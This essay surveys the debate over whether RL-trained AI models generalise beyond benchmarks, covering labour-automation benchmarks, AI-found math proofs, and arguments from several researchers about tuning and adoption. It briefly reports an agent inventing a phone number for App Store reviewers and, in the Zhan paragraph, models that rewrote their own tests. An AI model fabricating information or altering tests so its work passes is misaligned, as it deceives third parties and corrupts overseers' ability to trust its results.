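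The gap is also shrinking, at least on tests that stay close to paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often a model completes a freelance project at least as well as a paid professional did. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best rate rose from 2.5% at the benchmark's release to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5, partly because the software around the models improved. In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own tasks, and the models failed at all of them. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* says he would rather have rewritten Claude Opus 4.5's draft article from scratch. By October, Epoch had dropped one chart-making task from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

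Benchmark scores sometimes understate what a model can do. Kapoor and colleagues point out that an agent may fail a task because of a CAPTCHA or a small budget, even though it would have succeeded with a little help. They asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store, which meant completing Apple's forms and passing its review. The agent succeeded with one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. It also made up a phone number for the reviewers. The whole job cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on development. Because this was a single success, it shows that the agent can do the task but not how often it would succeed.

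### Open problems in mathematics

The results that fit Sutskever's argument worst come from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, October 2026). On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. *Claude claims a math proof as AI agents reshape research* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic also posted a Lean proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the question of whether P equals NP.

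Nobody had found these proofs before, so they weren't in any training set, and contamination can't explain the results. Practice on benchmark questions doesn't fully explain them either. Sutskever expected the heavily practised student in his analogy to have the less promising career, but models trained on a vast number of problems became extremely good at research, which is what a mathematician's career consists of.

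Still, mathematics is about the most favourable field for current training methods. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that RL environments began with mathematics and code, and that these remain the most plentiful. Mathematical tasks are easy to produce because they need only a problem and an answer that a computer can check. A computer can also check proofs written in Lean. The models went from problems with known answers to far harder problems in the same field. This is impressive generalisation, but Sutskever was mostly concerned with generalisation from one kind of work to another.

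Reliable checking also makes a high failure rate tolerable, because wrong answers can be discarded. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each. It solved or made progress on 372 of them, or about 9%, which is a very high rate for open problems. An assistant that got 9% of expense reports right would be useless, and there is no equivalent of Lean for checking whether a chart is too cluttered.

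Models have also succeeded outside mathematics. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Writers at the newsletter Latent Space had early access to GPT-6 Astra, tried it on every practical task they could think of, and judged it a fully capable AI engineer. But theoretical physics relies heavily on mathematics, and companies have trained models longest in mathematics and software engineering.

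It would help to know how much training in mathematics improves a model at unrelated work. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematical tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other capabilities. If so, a company could train a model to prove famous conjectures without giving it much of the judgement that Epoch found missing. But this is one person's impression, and the founder sells training environments.

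## How have other researchers responded?

Only a few people answered Sutskever directly. Among them, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, went through the interview point by point in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever* (2025). Most others took up the same questions independently. Hardly any deny that companies tune models to benchmarks. They disagree far more about how widely skills learned through RL generalise, and about how much of the models' modest economic effect comes from slow adoption.

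### Do companies build environments around benchmarks?

Andrej Karpathy, another of OpenAI's founders, says in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025) that he lost trust in benchmarks during 2025. He published the review about three weeks after Sutskever's interview and didn't mention it. Sutskever had suggested that people borrow from the evals inadvertently, but Karpathy wrote that teams "inevitably" build training environments close to the benchmarks. His reason is that a computer has to be able to score a benchmark's tasks, and the kind of RL that companies now rely on needs tasks with the same property, so a published benchmark is also a template for training tasks. The model becomes very good at tasks close to a benchmark and can stay surprisingly weak at others.

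He doesn't give an example of a team doing this, but his reasoning depends little on anyone's motives. Even researchers who never looked at a benchmark would prefer tasks that a computer can check, so their training would still drift towards the kinds of work that benchmarks test. Telling them to ignore benchmarks would achieve little, because they would still need better ways to grade the work that benchmarks leave out.

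This may also explain an observation by Mowshowitz. He agrees that models are less useful than their benchmark scores suggest, but says this is true even of models from companies that hardly target benchmarks. If he is right, imitating the evals can't be the only cause. He doesn't name the companies, though, and outsiders would struggle to check his claim.

Adding new questions to a benchmark, as LiveBench does, guards against contamination but not against training on the test task, which is the problem Karpathy described. This weakens the objection to Karpathy that a good score on such a benchmark should reflect real ability. To expose training on the test task, the organisers would also have to change the kind of task, and then they couldn't easily compare this year's scores with last year's.

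*AI in 2025* (2025), an editorial for an annual review of AI safety research, attributes only part of the year's apparent progress to tuning. It divides that progress into real gains in general ability, hidden contamination, "benchmaxxing" (tuning a model to a small set of fixed examples) and "usemaxxing" (using RL to perfect a small set of narrow tasks). The editorial suggests 25% for each, with low confidence. Someone with no idea of the sizes would also guess an equal split, so readers shouldn't rely much on the figure.

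The distinction between the last two is more useful. A company might train its model on expense reports because customers will pay for that. The model may generalise as badly as Sutskever thinks, but it does something people want, and the company didn't get the idea from a benchmark.

### Does RL itself make models narrower?

Sutskever's "whimsical" explanation, that RL makes models too single-minded, has had less attention. Some of the best material on it is in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, a discussion Patel hosted in September 2026. His guests were Beren Millidge of Zyphra, Charlie O'Neill of Baseten, and John Schulman of Thinking Machines, who earlier led the human feedback work behind ChatGPT.

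According to Zhang Yaqi's Chinese-language summary, *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"), Schulman said that models trained with RL keep returning to the same themes and character names when they write stories. This narrowing is a loss of variety, which isn't the same as a loss of ability. In O'Neill's experience, however, RL preserves a model's general abilities better than repeatedly updating it with small batches of examples to imitate, which begins to erode those abilities after a few hundred updates. RL changes the model's internal weights much less, which is why it preserves those abilities better but also adds little new knowledge.

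*AI in 2025* includes a rough check on Sutskever's argument, using a method called ADeLe that scores a model on many separate abilities. None of the scores fell between GPT-3 and GPT-4, or between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first model of the new RL type. Between o1 and its successor o3, 11% fell. Sutskever's explanation predicts declines like these, but this is a single comparison, and the two models may differ in other ways.

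Millidge pointed out that Sutskever left out "mid-training", a stage companies now run between pre-training and RL that includes large amounts of artificially generated reasoning. Millidge estimated that this takes a model 80% of the way to where it ends up after RL. Someone has to choose this material, just as with RL tasks, so a team could take inspiration from the evals well before RL begins. An outsider who looked only at a company's RL environments would miss that influence.

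### Can tasks that people choose teach general skills?

In a 2025 blog post, Millidge compared current training to the era of expert systems, when programmers wrote specialists' knowledge into software as explicit rules. Companies now pay doctors and other experts billions of dollars to write questions and worked answers aimed at particular abilities, and the models learn to imitate them. He thought the need for so much tailored material suggested that the models lack something essential about learning. He moved his forecast for human-level AI slightly later.

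Patel (2025) quoted Millidge in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, a week after the Sutskever interview, and turned the point into a dilemma. If models will soon learn on the job, building in skills beforehand is pointless, and if they won't, human-level AI is not close, because people don't have to rehearse every piece of software they might use. Patel thinks the companies' spending shows they don't expect such learning soon, since they would hardly pay to teach a model Excel if they expected it to pick up Excel by itself.

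Patel's best example came from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher called this a textbook problem and said it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel answers that each lab prepares its slides in its own way and the biologist will have a different small task next week, so nobody can profitably build a training pipeline for each.

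The dilemma leaves out a middle case, in which models generalise somewhat and each new skill takes a little less training than the one before. Companies could keep adding skills for years and automate a great deal of work without building a model that learns like a person. Patel concedes that it makes sense to build in the use of common tools, such as browsers, once. So the disagreement depends on how much of a typical job is the same for every employer, which nobody in this debate has measured.

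In February 2026 Patel put the question to Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, in *We are near the end of the exponential*. Amodei said that Anthropic doesn't build RL environments to cover every skill, and he compared them to the text used in pre-training. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on about a billion words of mostly literary text, and getting better at that text didn't help the model much with other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a wide range of web pages and began to do things nobody had trained it to do. For example, it could continue a list of house sizes and prices, in effect performing a crude linear regression. Amodei thinks RL is broadening in the same way, from competition mathematics to code and then to many other tasks.

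The history partly supports Sutskever's argument, but GPT-2 was also a much larger model, so wider data wasn't the only change. That data also took little effort to collect, because millions of people had already written the web pages for their own reasons. In his interview with Patel, Sutskever described pre-training text as "the whole world as projected by people onto text". An RL task, by contrast, exists only if someone thinks of it and can write a grader for it.

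Brian Zhan, a venture investor, made a similar complaint in *The RL Environment Land Grab*, a talk at the ICML conference in 2026. He said that RL environments carry the limitations of the people who make them and are "gameable by construction". Karpathy called the rewards in this kind of RL non-gameable, which seems inconsistent with the models that rewrote their own tests. Zhan would rather back companies that get their feedback from the physical world, for example by testing new materials in a laboratory. His investments give him a financial interest in which approach wins.

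Zhan also says the leading labs are budgeting billions for environments. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted $200 to $2,000 per task, and at those prices a billion dollars would buy between half a million and five million tasks. So the number of tasks is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Variety is harder to buy, and another hundred thousand coding problems wouldn't add much of it.

Generalisation is also harder to measure with RL than it was with the early models. Amodei recalls that researchers could measure how well those models predicted many other kinds of text. With RL, the interesting question is whether training on tasks that a computer can check improves performance on tasks that it can't check, which are hard to score.

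Amodei told Patel that "we already see substantial generalization" from one to the other, whereas *AI in 2025* called this unclear after two years of trying. Amodei can see results that Anthropic hasn't published, but he also sells the models, and he gave no figures. Millidge, who had been more pessimistic the year before, now partly agrees with Amodei. Patel had asked which technical obstacle would be the most likely reason if superintelligence hadn't transformed the world by 2036. Millidge described models that are extremely good at whatever people put into a benchmark or an environment but still fall short in the real world. This is very close to Sutskever's account, but Millidge thought the problem was unlikely to last, because RL already generalises in practice.

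In Amodei's favor, RL starts with a model that has already learned from a large part of the internet, so the RL tasks may not need to be nearly as broad as that text was. They might only have to teach habits that are useful almost everywhere, such as checking one's work.

Still, Amodei admits some doubt about tasks that are hard to verify, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. If he is wrong, he expects models to handle all the tasks that can be verified but only some of the others.

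Sutskever's comparison with people has drawn objections too. Mowshowitz replied that humans "do not actually generalize all that well". Amodei accepts that models need far more data than people do but guesses that this probably doesn't matter. He places training somewhere between evolution and individual learning, because a model starts from random weights while a human brain starts with a structure that evolution shaped. Sutskever had already considered evolution and didn't think it could explain how people learn mathematics or code.

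Amodei relies on the context window, the text a model can take into account at once, for learning on the job. A million tokens can hold what would take a person days or weeks to read. Patel objected that programming is unusually well suited to this, because so much of what a newcomer must learn is already in the codebase. He still hired people to pick clips from his transcripts, because a model did "a seven-out-of-ten job" and he couldn't coach it as he would an employee. By September, according to an advertisement on his podcast, his team was using an assistant called Grok Bot to suggest edits and clips, guided by a file of his preferences. The advertisement isn't good evidence of the assistant's quality, but it shows how a company might work around the problem without solving it.

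### Does slow adoption explain the gap?

One commentator wrote on the day of the interview that the gap between benchmark scores and usefulness shouldn't have puzzled Sutskever, because there was never a good reason to expect one to track the other. When a benchmark doesn't measure what you want, you look for a better one, as François Chollet did with ARC-AGI. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats benchmark scores as forecasts of economic impact. But under Goodhart's law, a benchmark that was once a rough guide still becomes a worse one when researchers target it, and this may have happened even to ARC-AGI.

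Amodei attributes part of the gap to customers. He says the models' abilities are growing fast and their spread through the economy follows somewhat behind. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year, from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024, and to $9 or 10 billion in 2025. His best argument is that individual developers and startups adopt a product like Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, many months before large companies do. They all get the same model, so its abilities can't explain the delay. A large company has to get legal and security approval for the tool, then persuade managers to introduce it to perhaps 3,000 developers.

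Patel calls this explanation "cope". He argues that companies hire people all the time, although hiring is slow and risky. A new employee needs months to learn the business, and the employer can't be sure beforehand that they are any good. An AI model could read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes, and every copy of a proven model is equally good. If models could do the work of employees, companies would be rushing to use them. He told Amodei that employers pay more than $50 trillion a year in wages. That is about 5,000 times Anthropic's revenue for 2025, though the wages cover much manual work that no chatbot could do.

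The hiring comparison is strong, but it leaves out companies' experience with hiring. They have long-established contracts and procedures for giving new hires access to their systems, and they are still working these out for AI. The revenue figures don't settle the matter either, because sales rise both when a model improves and when more customers discover what it could already do.

Another of Amodei's figures supports Patel's side more than his own. Anthropic has few of the obstacles he described, and he said that AI was already writing 90% of the lines of code there. Yet he guessed that coding models were making the work only 15 to 20% faster overall, up from about 5% six months earlier. He mentioned Amdahl's law, by which making a share p of the work instantaneous speeds up the whole job by a factor of 1/(1 − p). A speed-up of 15 to 20% is therefore equivalent to removing 13 to 17% of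 the working time. Slow adoption can't be the main reason for such a small gain at a company that builds the models and uses them heavily.

Models could also be less useful than their benchmark scores suggest without having been tuned to the benchmarks. Schulman said that people are amazed by each new model and take it for human-level AI, but after a month or so it "starts to feel dumb" as they find where it has worse judgement or can't check its own work. Those weaknesses slow down the rest of the work, so a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher 100 times as productive. On this account, a model's coding score can reflect real ability even if the model makes little difference to the job.

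People's views on benchmarks don't determine their views on adoption. Karpathy strongly distrusts benchmarks, but he doubts that the industry has realised even 10% of existing models' potential. Mowshowitz agrees with Patel that models have had less impact so far than their intelligence implies, and adds only "give it time".

Patel has become much more optimistic about the pace of progress. In December 2025 he expected human-level AI within a decade or two, and found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would work out how to build it. By November 2026, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he defended an essay in which he predicts superintelligence by 2030. He still complains about the models' learning and says that the abilities they lack make them less productive.
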